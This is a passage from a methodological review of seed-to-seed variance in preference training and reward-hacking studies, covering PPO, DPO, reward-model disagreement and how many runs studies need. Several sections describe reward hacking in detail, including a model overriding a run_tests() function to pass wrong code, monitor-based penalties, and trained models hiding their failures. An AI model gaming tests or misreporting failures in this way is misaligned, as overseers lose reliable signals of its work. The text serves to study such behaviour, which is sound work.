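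These estimates determine how many seeds a study needs for 80 percent power. Detecting a true gap of 20 points requires 3 seeds per network, a gap of 10 points requires 11, and a gap of 5 points requires 43. Replaying every network three times would lower the last figure only from 43 to 36, because replays can't average out differences that arose in training. The pilot's three seeds could therefore have detected only a gap of about 20 points or more with that power.

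The 20-point figure understates the gap needed, because the formula treats the run-to-run variation as known, while someone with only three seeds has to estimate it from those same runs. An ordinary t-test on three pairs would need a true gap of nearly 40 points for the same power. The pilot reached the right conclusion partly because the true gap was so large, and most gains that mitigation papers report are much smaller.

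Using the same seeds for both networks barely reduced the noise, although researchers often hope that doing so will help. The seed counts imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about 12 points, the same as for two unrelated sets of runs.

The required number of seeds also depends on what the researcher measures. Reveron-Fonseca classified a network as having "acquired" the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. When he replayed the saved networks, the classification changed for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance in this classification, and detecting a 10-point difference in the acquisition rate would take 93 seeds. A mitigation study that uses a threshold to classify runs as "hacked" or "not hacked" could have the same problem.

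Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the fixed set of 64 test maps, but 178 if it extends to new maps. For the broader claim, adding maps would be far more efficient than adding seeds. The nearest equivalent to the set of maps in RLHF is the set of test prompts.

Running 30 seeds still did not explain the gap. Reveron-Fonseca then gave a memory-free network of the same size one extra input, the number of steps since the episode began. Over 20 seeds, it succeeded on 91.7 percent of a new set of maps, compared with 95.0 percent for the network with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from knowing how many steps had passed. Discovering this took a different experiment, as it did for the shortened stories in the RLHF replication described by ICLR Blogposts.

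The exact seed counts apply to one task, one algorithm and very small networks, so they can't be carried over to RLHF. RLHF studies can still use the method, because it needs only saved models and repeated evaluations.

### Why a pretrained start might make RLHF more stable

In RLHF, unlike in these experiments, the policy can already do the task fairly well when reinforcement learning begins. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this removes much of the instability that PPO was designed to control.

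The researchers first measured how a fine-tuned Llama model spreads probability over possible next tokens. After the opening token, the most likely next token had about 60 percent of the probability and the top 16 had over 90 percent, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Because the policy has few realistic options at each step, the researchers expect large, erratic updates to be rare. Clipping, a safeguard in PPO, limits how far one update can move the policy. In their RLHF experiments it applied less than 5 percent of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. They also varied a setting that reduces noise in PPO's learning signal but adds some systematic error. The policy earned the most reward with the least noise reduction.

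Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that RLHF can use simpler algorithms. The variance they discuss is noise in the gradient, the estimated direction in which to adjust the policy. None of these tests measures how much final scores differ between seeds, but there are good reasons to expect a strong starting policy to reduce that variation too. A robot controller with random weights may never find the behaviour that earns reward, whereas a fine-tuned language model gets useful feedback from its first batch of responses. Policies that begin with the same few likely words will also tend to produce similar training data. If a KL penalty then keeps them near their common starting point, they have less room to diverge.

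Some measurements on language models fit this expectation, though they come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models with three seeds per condition. Scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.8 points for two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a supervised one. By contrast, Tanaka and Mahmood found far more variation in robot control than in supervised image classification.

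Other results are less reassuring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, reports a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per arm. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), models that began from three different sets of example solutions reached similar final scores, but only with a training recipe designed for stability. This suggests that the recipe mattered at least as much as the starting point.

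The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain relative to the standard deviation, so lower variation alone would not justify fewer runs. In Colas and colleagues' example, the gain was about 1.2 standard deviations, which required ten or more runs. An RLHF study with a 1.2-point gain and a standard deviation of 1 point needs just as many.

### What a strong start leaves untouched

A better starting policy does not correct the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results imply that two policies with the same start can still learn from different mistakes if their reward models come from different seeds. The start also offers less protection as the policy moves away from it during training. Mitigations are meant for that later stage, where Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

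Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study overoptimization, and they report each method's win rate at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which could hide a later collapse. On a dialogue task, their Llama policy trained with PPO gave answers averaging about 16 tokens and won 32.0 percent of comparisons, while a policy trained with a simpler algorithm averaged 47 tokens and won 55.3 percent. The PPO result looks odd for a stable process, but they report no spread across seeds, so a reader can't tell whether PPO reliably performs this way on the task or one run went wrong.

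Exploits that the policy rarely produces are another source of variation, and concentrated probabilities may make it worse. Suppose the starting model produces a certain exploit once in a million responses, and training samples a million responses, as it did in Huang and colleagues' work. If that rate stayed constant, 37 percent of runs would never produce the exploit. In the rest, training would have time to reinforce the exploit only if it appeared early enough. The same recipe could then yield some policies that hack and some that don't, even though each update was small and well behaved.

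The policy also continues to train on its own samples, so early differences can grow. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) tested how much of the variation in robot control comes from the starting point. Pairs of runs shared the same initial network and first experience, but all later randomness was independent. Their results were barely correlated, so most of the variation arose during training, and sharing a start did little to reduce it. The networks started from random weights, so the experiment does not show what effect a competent start would have.

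*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) also found a large spread between seeds, in an experiment on a language model. The researchers left the model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to adjust an image that it receives as input. Every run began with the same image, and the seed affected only the order of the prompts and the sampled responses. Three seeds scored between 68.4 and 83.2 percent on a tool-use test, but finished within three points of one another on a set of school mathematics problems. This is evidence that sampling alone can produce a large spread. It doesn't show that sampling normally does so in RLHF, because training an image is unusual and conventional fine-tuning varied much less on the tool-use test.

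There is also some direct evidence of instability in RLHF. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports that this instability arises mostly early in training, when errors in deciding which tokens earned the reward can grow before the policy settles. The two runs that went wrong for Huang and colleagues also started from a pretrained model.

Researchers could settle the disagreement by training one RLHF recipe about 20 times from the same starting model and examining the distribution of gold scores. They would need to measure the scores at several distances from that model, including beyond the point where the gold score usually peaks, and retrain the reward model in some of the runs. If the scores varied little compared with the gains that papers claim, and no run collapsed, a few seeds would be enough for that recipe. Twenty runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse rate of up to about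 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the scores spread out or split into two groups as training continued, the warnings from deep reinforcement learning would apply in full.

Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation implies that scores should vary more when training starts from a weaker model. Repeating the experiment with a weaker starting model would test this. The spread was smaller among the 32-billion-parameter code models than among the 7-billion-parameter ones, which is consistent with the explanation, but model size changes many things besides the quality of the starting model.

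## How much preference training varies between runs

Huang and colleagues ran a small version of the twenty-run experiment when they reproduced the TL;DR summarisation project. They ran supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO with four seeds at each of three model sizes (1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), for a total of twelve complete pipelines. Only the data and the pretrained models stayed the same.

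### Reward-model accuracy and raw scores

The seed hardly affected the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the usual test. Given pairs of summaries, the 1B models picked the one people preferred in 62.8 percent of pairs, the 2.8B models in 66.9 percent and the 6.9B models in 68.9 percent. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

The raw scores varied much more. The average reward on the validation data had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.9 for the 1B models, 2.4 for the 2.8B models and 1.5 for the 6.9B models. These are large numbers on a scale where a lead of 2 means an 88 percent preference. But most of this variation is probably harmless, because the training objective depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing:

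$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

The zero point of the reward scale can therefore differ between training runs, but the spread of scores varied much less. Within a single 1B reward model, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.66, which varied by only 0.09 between seeds.

Huang and colleagues remove the offset by shifting each finished reward model so that human-written summaries score zero on average. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the offset can also differ from prompt to prompt, which a single shift can't correct. This is a problem when combining several reward models by taking the lowest or median score. They therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. If two policies had different reward models, a gap between their average proxy rewards may mean nothing.

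Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The standard deviation in accuracy between the 1B seeds was 1.3 points, about six times as large as on the Reddit posts. The news set is small, so a few borderline pairs may account for some of the difference.

### Two collapsed runs out of four

Using the same recipe, PPO trained policies of very different quality against four 1B reward models that were almost equally accurate. The GPT-3.5 judge gave two of the policies win rates under 20 percent, and those two had drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85 from their starting model.

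The KL penalty failed to restrain these policies because their reward models added more reward than the penalty subtracted. Huang and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.05, so a KL of 85 lowers the reward by 4.25 points. That is about two and a half times the standard deviation of a 1B reward model's scores, yet the two runs still finished with a higher total reward than the others.

The only warning sign was that the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 percent of the time on average, which is worse than chance, while the two larger sizes agreed 73 and 77 percent of the time. A policy that scored well with a 1B reward model could easily score badly with the judge. But accuracy on human labels would not have shown which two runs would fail, since all four reward models scored about the same.

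A mean and standard deviation describe a split like this badly. Suppose the two collapsed policies win 15 percent of comparisons and the other two win 45 percent. The mean is 30 percent and the standard deviation is 17 points, but no run scored near 30. A reader who assumes a normal distribution will take 30 percent as the most likely result of a fifth run, when it would probably land near 15 or 45.

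The standard deviation can also come out far too small. If half of all runs collapse, there is a one-in-four chance that three seeds will all collapse or all avoid collapse. Reporting the number of collapsed runs separately from the scores of the rest is more informative. Even then, two collapses in four runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 93 percent for the true collapse rate.

Huang and colleagues' design can't show which stage caused the collapses, because each pipeline had its own fine-tuned model, reward model and PPO run. A failed run may have had an exploitable reward model, an unlucky start to PPO, or both. Training several policies against each reward model would separate these explanations. The recipe may also have been fragile at this model size, because the researchers used one learning rate for all stages and models without tuning it.

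Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar split in a longer process. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against a small proxy reward model. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preferences. They then labelled new responses from the trained policy, trained a new reward model, and repeated the cycle for four rounds. They ran eight seeds of nearly every method, and note that three is common. Each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours to score the results, so eight seeds of one method took over 400 GPU-hours.

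In one method, each round started from a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing weights. The average gold score improved from round to round, but the individual curves show that seeds which had strongly overoptimized never recovered. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the blend repairs early damage. Starting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice.

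The main plots in that study group the gold scores by KL divergence and then average across seeds. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but at high KL the average covers only the runs that reached it, so it doesn't show how likely a run is to drift that far.

### Reward models that agree on the test set only

Eisenstein and colleagues use the term *underspecification* for a training process that gives consistent results on familiar data but inconsistent results elsewhere. The preference data rule out reward models that do badly on similar pairs, but many different reward models remain, and the seed determines which one a run produces.

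Two reward models can both judge 70 percent of pairs correctly and still disagree on as many as 60 percent of them, if they make their mistakes on entirely different pairs. Real reward models share many mistakes, so they disagree less than this on ordinary data. Disagreement becomes a problem when the policy's responses stop resembling that data.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared 25 reward models per task and size, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 points. They used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and then had the others score its choice. That model gave the response the highest score. Reward models from the same pretraining seed also scored it fairly high, while those from other pretraining seeds scored it significantly lower, probably because models that share a pretraining seed inherit some of the same mistakes and overrate the same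 bad responses.

PPO increased the disagreement between reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries for each prompt every 2,000 steps during training on TL;DR and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

A study that repeats only PPO, using the same reward model each time, therefore misses the variation between reward models. This variation grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is when mitigations are supposed to help.

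Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the pretraining seed matters for policies too. They gave 1B models from several pretraining runs the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Changing the pretraining seed noticeably altered which harmful prompts a model refused, while changing the post-training seed hardly did. The post-training seed mattered more for the overall refusal rate, accounting for about a fifth of the variance between models.

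### Disagreement measured in 2025 and 2026

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten reward models disagree about the same response. The variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7 points of reward. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected response in each pair also varied substantially between models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

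The paper describes its ten reward heads as independently trained, but they are closer to ten versions of the last layer of one model. The researchers partly trained a 2-billion-parameter model, froze it, and then trained the ten heads on top of it, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Ten full training runs could disagree more, because each would learn its own internal features. They could also disagree less, because the heads trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate and may have kept much of their random starting values. Variation in the score gap between two responses also doesn't prove that the heads rank responses differently, since doubling every score would change the gap but not which response scores higher.

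*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports results for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained through adapters with five different seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 points for the average score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and 7.2 points for the part of the test that checks whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. When the researchers repeated one seed five times, the standard deviation on that part fell to 0.8 points, so nearly all of the variation there came from the seed rather than the hardware.

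Repeating only one seed can also give a precise but misleading result. Five repeats of the fixed seed gave an average gain of 54.6 points on the safety questions, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. Across the five different seeds, the average gain on the same questions was 45.3, about nine points lower. This gap did not appear in the overall score, where the fixed seed was within a point of the five-seed average.

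### Eighty PPO runs per setting

Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 ordinary PPO policies in each of seven settings, which shows the spread far better than three or four runs can. Between 18 and 48 percent of the policies scored below the model they started from.

These figures are less serious than they sound. In six of the settings, a language model rated the aesthetic value of each response as a range on a 100-point scale. The policy's reward was a random number from that range, and the researchers took the middle of the range as the true score. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter policies trained this way had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the scores were roughly normal, the share of policies below the starting model implies that the average gain was less than one standard deviation. So PPO barely changed the score in these settings, and if it had changed nothing,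 evaluation noise alone would have put about half of the policies below the starting average.

The experiment shows a benefit that a small study would miss. The researchers' method lets the policy move less where the reward is more uncertain. It left the average score about the same but reduced the variance between policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9. With three runs per arm, the variances would have to differ by a factor of 19 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

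### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response gets a high reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the starting model was. Training raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the same formula as reward models.

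DPO might well vary less between runs than PPO because it trains on a fixed set of responses, so an unlucky sample early in training can't change the data that follow. One of Huang and colleagues' findings about DPO held at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. When they trained DPO models on the same pairs, in the same order, as their reward models, the DPO models' implied rewards predicted human choices less accurately than the reward models did.

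Researchers have reported several other sets of repeated DPO runs since the start of 2026. Some involve close relatives of DPO, such as SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model, and IPO, which trains the policy toward a fixed margin between the two responses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) proposes GAPO, which gives less weight to preference pairs whose ranking a small change to the model would weaken. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces yes-or-no preferences with graded ones. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses DPO to train a model to describe in words what its internal activations represent.

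| Study | Method | Seeds | Score | Average gain | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | DPO | 5 | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.8 points over the starting model | 0.6 |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | SimPO | 5 | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 points over the starting model | 3.6 |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | IPO | 5 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 points over the starting model | 3.6 |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | GAPO | 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 3.1 points over SimPO | 0.7 (SimPO: 1.4) |
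| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | Graded DPO | 3 | Two benchmarks | 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | DPO | 5 | Gist of the description | 0.089 over supervised fine-tuning | 0.010 (of the gain) |

Most of these spreads are small, both in absolute terms and relative to the reported gains. In *Learning Where It Matters*, the worst of the three GAPO runs (33.9 percent) scored higher than the best of the three SimPO runs (33.0 percent). If results vary by similar amounts in other DPO experiments, three to five seeds are enough to confirm a gain of several points.

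DPO's low standard deviation in *ActiveUltraFeedback* partly reflects how little DPO changed the model. It was about a fifth of DPO's gain, while the standard deviations for SimPO and IPO were about an eighth of their gains. Methods that change the model more seem to vary more between runs, so a reader can't apply a spread measured on a mild method to a more aggressive one.

The seed may not have mattered in those DPO runs. Averaged over four benchmarks, the standard deviation was 0.3 points across five seeds and 0.4 points across five repeats of the same seed. Hardware rounding differences were apparently enough to produce all of the variation. Variation increased only slightly when the researchers also reran the earlier automated step that chose which response pairs to train on. The average then varied by 0.6 points, around gains of 10 to 11 points.

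However, these experiments hold a lot fixed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same base model weights for every seed, so its spread across seeds excludes variation from pretraining. *ActiveUltraFeedback* samples and scores its responses only once. A new set of preference labels could change the results more than any of these seeds did.

Scores on part of a test can also vary more between seeds than the overall score does. *CaveBench* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with two seeds each of SimPO and KTO, another relative of DPO that learns from individual good and bad responses. The test asks for sequences of one to six events. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2 percent overall. The KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3 percent overall, but 35.0 and 41.5 percent on sequences of four events. On sequences of six events, they both scored 14.5 percent. A paper that claims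 an improvement on one subset therefore needs to report the spread between seeds for that subset.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models in five ways, with three seeds each, and measured how far they agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but it didn't consistently do so when GRPO followed it. The effect then depended on the model and on what the researchers measured.

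### Whether larger models vary less

Huang and colleagues describe overoptimized policies only at the smallest model size, which is the best evidence that larger models vary less in preference training. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because if size made no difference, two collapses among the twelve runs would both fall on the four runs at the smallest size about one time in eleven. The reward models also grew with the policies, so better reward models could explain the improvement just as well, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest.

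The variability of reward models shows no clear trend with size. In Huang and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of accuracy rose slightly with size on Reddit posts, from 0.2 to 0.4 points, and fell on news articles, from 1.3 to 0.3. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models became more variable with size on TL;DR, from 0.3 points at 220 million parameters to 0.8 at 3 billion, but followed no steady pattern on the other two tasks. The gap between reward models that shared a pretraining seed and those that did not remained at the largest size. The clearest decrease in variability with size comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which used checkable rewards rather than preferences.

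Comparing results across studies doesn't show much about how model size affects variation between runs, because the methods, data and benchmarks also differ. SimPO had a standard deviation of 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Learning Where It Matters*. That difference could be due to chance. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

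Four seeds per size are far too few to measure a trend in the standard deviation. Showing with 80 percent power that it halves between two sizes would take about 18 runs at each size. If runs split into collapses and successes, researchers would need to compare how often runs collapse at each size instead.

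## How much reward hacking and unrewarded behaviour vary between runs

Most of the spreads reported so far are in scores. But a mitigation is supposed to change how often a policy cheats, which can vary a great deal between runs with almost the same accuracy. The best evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program scores each answer, for instance by running the code it contains. This setting has no reward model to retrain, and researchers can count hacks directly instead of inferring them from a gold score.

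### Runs that hack and runs that don't

In December 2025, researchers released a benchmark of ways to stop Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from cheating on programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one, so a wrong solution can earn full reward. Before training, Qwen did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers. With no mitigation, the model learned the hack in every run within about 100 steps of GRPO, and the trained models used it on about 79 percent of test problems.

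The benchmark compares two mitigations that use a monitor to flag suspected hacks. The penalty subtracts reward from flagged answers, and screening leaves them out of the training update. The researchers combined each mitigation with five monitors and trained three seeds of every combination, for 15 runs per mitigation. Hacking rose above 20 percent in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40 to 60 percent.

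Averaging across runs hides this all-or-nothing pattern. One penalty arm averaged 15 percent hacking, but hacking emerged in only one of its runs, as would happen if that run reached 45 percent and two others stayed near zero. In another arm, hacking emerged in two of the three runs. The researchers concluded that looking at only one run would often have misled them.

Three runs per arm can also be misleading. If penalties and screening were equally prone to hacking, a split at least as uneven as four against one would occur about a third of the time. The benchmark's significance tests average over the seeds and then compare scores problem by problem, so, like Gauthier and colleagues' test over prompts, they provide little evidence about what a fourth seed would do.

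All the unprotected runs hacked, so outcomes varied only among runs with a mitigation. At a rate of 0.09 percent and 256 answers per step, a run would produce the hack about once every four steps from the start. The mitigated runs presumably differed in whether training reinforced the hack faster than the mitigation suppressed it. A study that measures run-to-run variation only on the baseline could therefore badly underestimate the variation among mitigated runs.

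*hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code generation, reports runs with ten seeds at each of two values of λ, which apparently sets the strength of the mitigation. The researchers classed a run as hacking if its programs passed the visible tests much more often than the full set. Some runs collapsed, and their programs passed no tests.

| λ | Hacking | Honest | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
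| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The mitigation probably works, but a study with one run per arm would have only a 49 percent chance of drawing a run with hacking at λ = 0 and one without it at λ = 10. Someone who picked three of the ten λ = 10 runs at random would see no hacking 47 percent of the time.

The labels also need checking against the scores. The one "honest" run at λ = 0 passed the visible tests 8 percent of the time and never passed the full set, so it had hardly learned anything. At λ = 10, a run with a 25-point gap between visible and full tests counts as honest, while one with a 33-point gap counts as hacking, and the other hacking run had a gap of 85 points. Most of these outcomes are far apart, but the number of runs counted as hacking depends on where the researchers put the cutoff.

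### How long hacking takes to appear

Whether a run counts as hacked also depends on when training stops. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the timing with 325 GRPO runs under 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. They used Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, mostly with the same run_tests() loophole. If $H_t$ is the share of sampled answers that hack at training step *t*, they define the onset of hacking as

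$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}$$

A run that never reaches one half gets the last step of training as its onset.

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with eight recipes, using ten seeds for each. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average error was 23.5 percent. One recipe with a low learning rate had zero error, probably because hacking never took over and every run's onset was recorded as the same final step. For the other seven, the error ranged from 9 to 45 percent and averaged 27 percent.

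The difference between two five-run medians overstates how far either is from the recipe's true median, because both are noisy. The error against the true median would be smaller by a factor of roughly √2, which makes it about 17 percent. That is still large enough that if a mitigation moves the median onset from step 100 to step 115, five runs per arm can't reliably distinguish the change from luck. Ranking recipes is difficult for the same reason. The order of the eight recipes in one set of five runs had a correlation of only 0.67 with their order in the other set.

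Some effects are much larger than this noise. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of the smaller model to build a simulator of how hacking spreads from one training problem to others. They used it to choose four new orderings of the training problems, which in real runs delayed hacking by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary orderings. The simulator also predicted median onsets with an error of 11.3 percent, better than five real runs did. Part of its advantage is that it averages over 100 simulated runs, so chance affects only the real runs its predictions are compared with. It also needs little compute, since the ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each.

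Variation in when hacking starts could account for some of the all-or-nothing results. If a recipe's onset varies between steps 150 and 250 and training stops at step 200, some runs will look clean and others thoroughly hacked, even though all of them would have started hacking by step 250. The December 2025 benchmark trained for 200 steps, so a few of its clean runs might have started hacking if training had continued.

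### Whether a model admits that it failed

Hacks earn reward, but training can also change behaviour that does not affect the reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such behaviour differs between runs. In their main task, Countdown, a model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. If it fails, it can say so, give a wrong answer without comment, or claim to have succeeded. Its failure disclosure rate is the share of finished but failed attempts in which it admits failure.

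Every run started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been trained on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. Each run then used 300 steps of GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. Across 20 seeds, the share of problems solved ranged from 34.0 to 49.0 percent, while disclosure of failure ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 percent. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for disclosure as for problems solved, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 5.5.

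Evaluation noise explains little of this variation. Each model answered the same 20 prompts 24 times and failed on roughly 280 of the 480 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for disclosure, while the standard deviation between runs was 18.5 points. The starting model had failed on all 20 prompts and admitted it, but disclosure varied just as widely on 80 others. Accuracy was steadier still on the full set of 100 problems, where solve rates varied no more than expected from the limited number of problems.

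A paper with only one run could have reported that reinforcement learning severely reduces the model's honesty about its failures or that it improves it, depending on the run. The starting model disclosed 67.7 percent of its failures. The trained models averaged 62.8 percent, with ten above the starting model and ten below. A run's accuracy would not have helped to predict its disclosure rate, because the two were uncorrelated across runs. An early measurement would have helped little, because the runs' ranking on disclosure at step 150 barely predicted their ranking at step 300.

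Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, another task (finding the shortest path through a grid) and PPO.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure range | Solve range | Standard deviation (disclosure, solve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% | 18.5, 4.7 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% | 25.5, 3.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% | 34.9, 4.4 |
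| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% | 28.1, 12.2 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% | 23.8, 10.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% | 4.7, 1.3 |

The instability persists in the two larger models, but their accuracy was unstable too. The 32B runs also used a different set-up, in which an instruction in the prompt, rather than earlier training, made the model report failures. The range in the table comes from a conservative phrase detector. After calibration against blind readings of the answers, the range is 17.3 to 100 percent.

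Not all models show this effect. A distilled version of the 1.5B model stayed within 8 points across its runs, and a Phi-4 model disclosed most of its failures in every run. Those checks had only three runs each, so they are weak evidence of stability. Some of the spread may also come from timing, as with the onset of hacking. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, disclosure fell to 4 percent or less in all of them, at least by the main detector. But five 7B runs still ranged from 0 to 92 percent at that step.

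### The same seed with different rounding

Rounding can still differ between runs with the same seed. When updating a model on 32 answers, a computer can process them one at a time and add up the results, or process them in larger groups. The update is mathematically the same either way, but the rounding differs. Feng and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with one seed and six different groupings. Disclosure ended at 18.6, 51.9, 64.4, 78.7, 83.6 and 84.8 percent, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7 and 46.3 percent. The standard deviation of the six disclosure rates is about 25 points, so changing the grouping affected disclosure about as much as changing the seed.

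Repeating one grouping on the same type of processor gave identical results all five times. Moving to another type of processor changed the answers from the first step onward, and disclosure ended at 20.4 percent instead of 78.7 percent.

A mitigation changes the updates far more than rounding does, so giving the baseline and the mitigation the same seed is unlikely to remove much of the random variation from their comparison here, just as it didn't in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world.

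The researchers also tested whether chance early in training decides the outcome. They saved the full state of a run at step 150, including the optimizer and the order of the remaining prompts, then continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates between 11.2 and 88.0 percent, the widest spread in eight such tests. Half of the tests tracked a meaningless phrase instead of disclosure, and some started at step 240. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 percentage points. Sampling alone can therefore produce a large spread in ordinary fine-tuning, even when the runs are identical until halfway through.

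### Why accuracy varies less

Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that training keeps the behaviour it specifies stable and lets the rest drift. Their best evidence comes from two experiments in which they added the phrase "Thanks for the question" to training examples and the reward did not depend on it. In the first, the phrase appeared in a random half of the examples, so nothing in a prompt indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the models used it between 0 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. In the second, the phrase always appeared when the prompt contained one marker and never when it contained another. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

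*Why2Speak* (2026) offers another example, on a small scale. It measures how much a model's behaviour depends on the reasoning it writes down. Three runs that rewarded only accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on this measure. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but one had the opposite sign from the other two. Three runs that also rewarded faithful reasoning scored between +0.063 and +0.110. The explanation predicts this narrower range, but with three runs per arm, even the roughly 15-fold difference in variance could be due to chance.

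Behaviour outside the headline score can be more stable than the score itself. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek model with three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length. They used supervised fine-tuning, and presumably every training example showed the model which language to use, so this result also fits the explanation.

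The code-training experiments in *Correctness vs Efficiency* show a milder kind of hacking. If the reward uses only small tests, a policy can earn it with programs that are too slow for large inputs. The 32-billion-parameter policies trained with this reward ran out of time or memory on 17.3 percent of attempts at hard problems, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three seeds. With the full set of tests, the figure was 8.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Overall accuracy hardly differed (61.7 and 61.6 percent) and had a standard deviation of half a point or less.

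The failure types varied more between runs than accuracy did. In one condition, the rate of wrong or crashing programs had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, though some of that may come from measuring failures only on the hard problems. The mitigation, a stricter reward, reduced the rate of slow programs by 8.6 points, many times the standard error, so three seeds were more than enough to detect the effect. Every policy wrote some slow programs, but once a policy finds a way to replace the tests, other behaviour soon earns it little extra reward.

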